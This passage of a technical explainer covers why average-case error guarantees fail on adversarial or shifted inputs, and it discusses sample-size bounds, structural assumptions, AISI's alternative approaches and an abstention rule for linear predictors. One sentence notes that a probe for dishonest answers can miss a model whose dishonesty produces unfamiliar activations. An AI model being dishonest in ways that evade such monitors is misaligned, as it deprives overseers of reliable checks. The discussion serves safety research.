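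Average guarantees suit such cases poorly, partly because it takes many tests to show that an error rate is very low. Even for a single fixed predictor, n tests without an error show with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million tests without an error, and a system that answers a million questions a day could still make an error every day.

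An attacker who can choose the input will look for the rare inputs that cause failure, so their low probability under the training distribution no longer protects against them. A probe for dishonest answers has a similar problem if the model it monitors is dishonest in a way that produces activations unlike those in the probe's training data.

Without structural assumptions, a guarantee for every input requires an impractical amount of data. If the correct answer is known only to change gradually, the training points must form something like a net, with a point near every possible input, and the number of points needed grows exponentially with the dimension. Ben-David and colleagues also proved in 2010 that guarantees for a new distribution are impossible without some relation between it and the training distribution.

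Structure can reduce the number of training points needed to a reasonable level, as it does when the correct answer is a linear function of the input. But it may be impossible to tell from data in the training distribution whether the function is still linear elsewhere. The safety case then depends more on the assumption that it is than on the number of training points.

AISI also lists approaches that do not require a system to be correct on every input. One is to search for inputs that cause failures and train on them, though this often generalises poorly, and it is hard to know whether the search has found every kind of failure. Another is to limit what the system can do when it errs. A third is to let the system abstain on unfamiliar inputs.

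For a linear predictor with n below d, the earlier bound for noise-free labels gives a simple rule for abstaining. The minimum-norm interpolator's error on an input is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the input's component perpendicular to all the training inputs, so the predictor can abstain when this length is large. Computing the length doesn't require knowing the correct answer or the distribution of new inputs. In the example with x₂ = 2x₁, the input (1, −2) has a perpendicular component of length 1.8, so the rule would flag it.

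The rule limits the error on every input it accepts, but it accepts almost none if new inputs vary evenly in far more than n directions.
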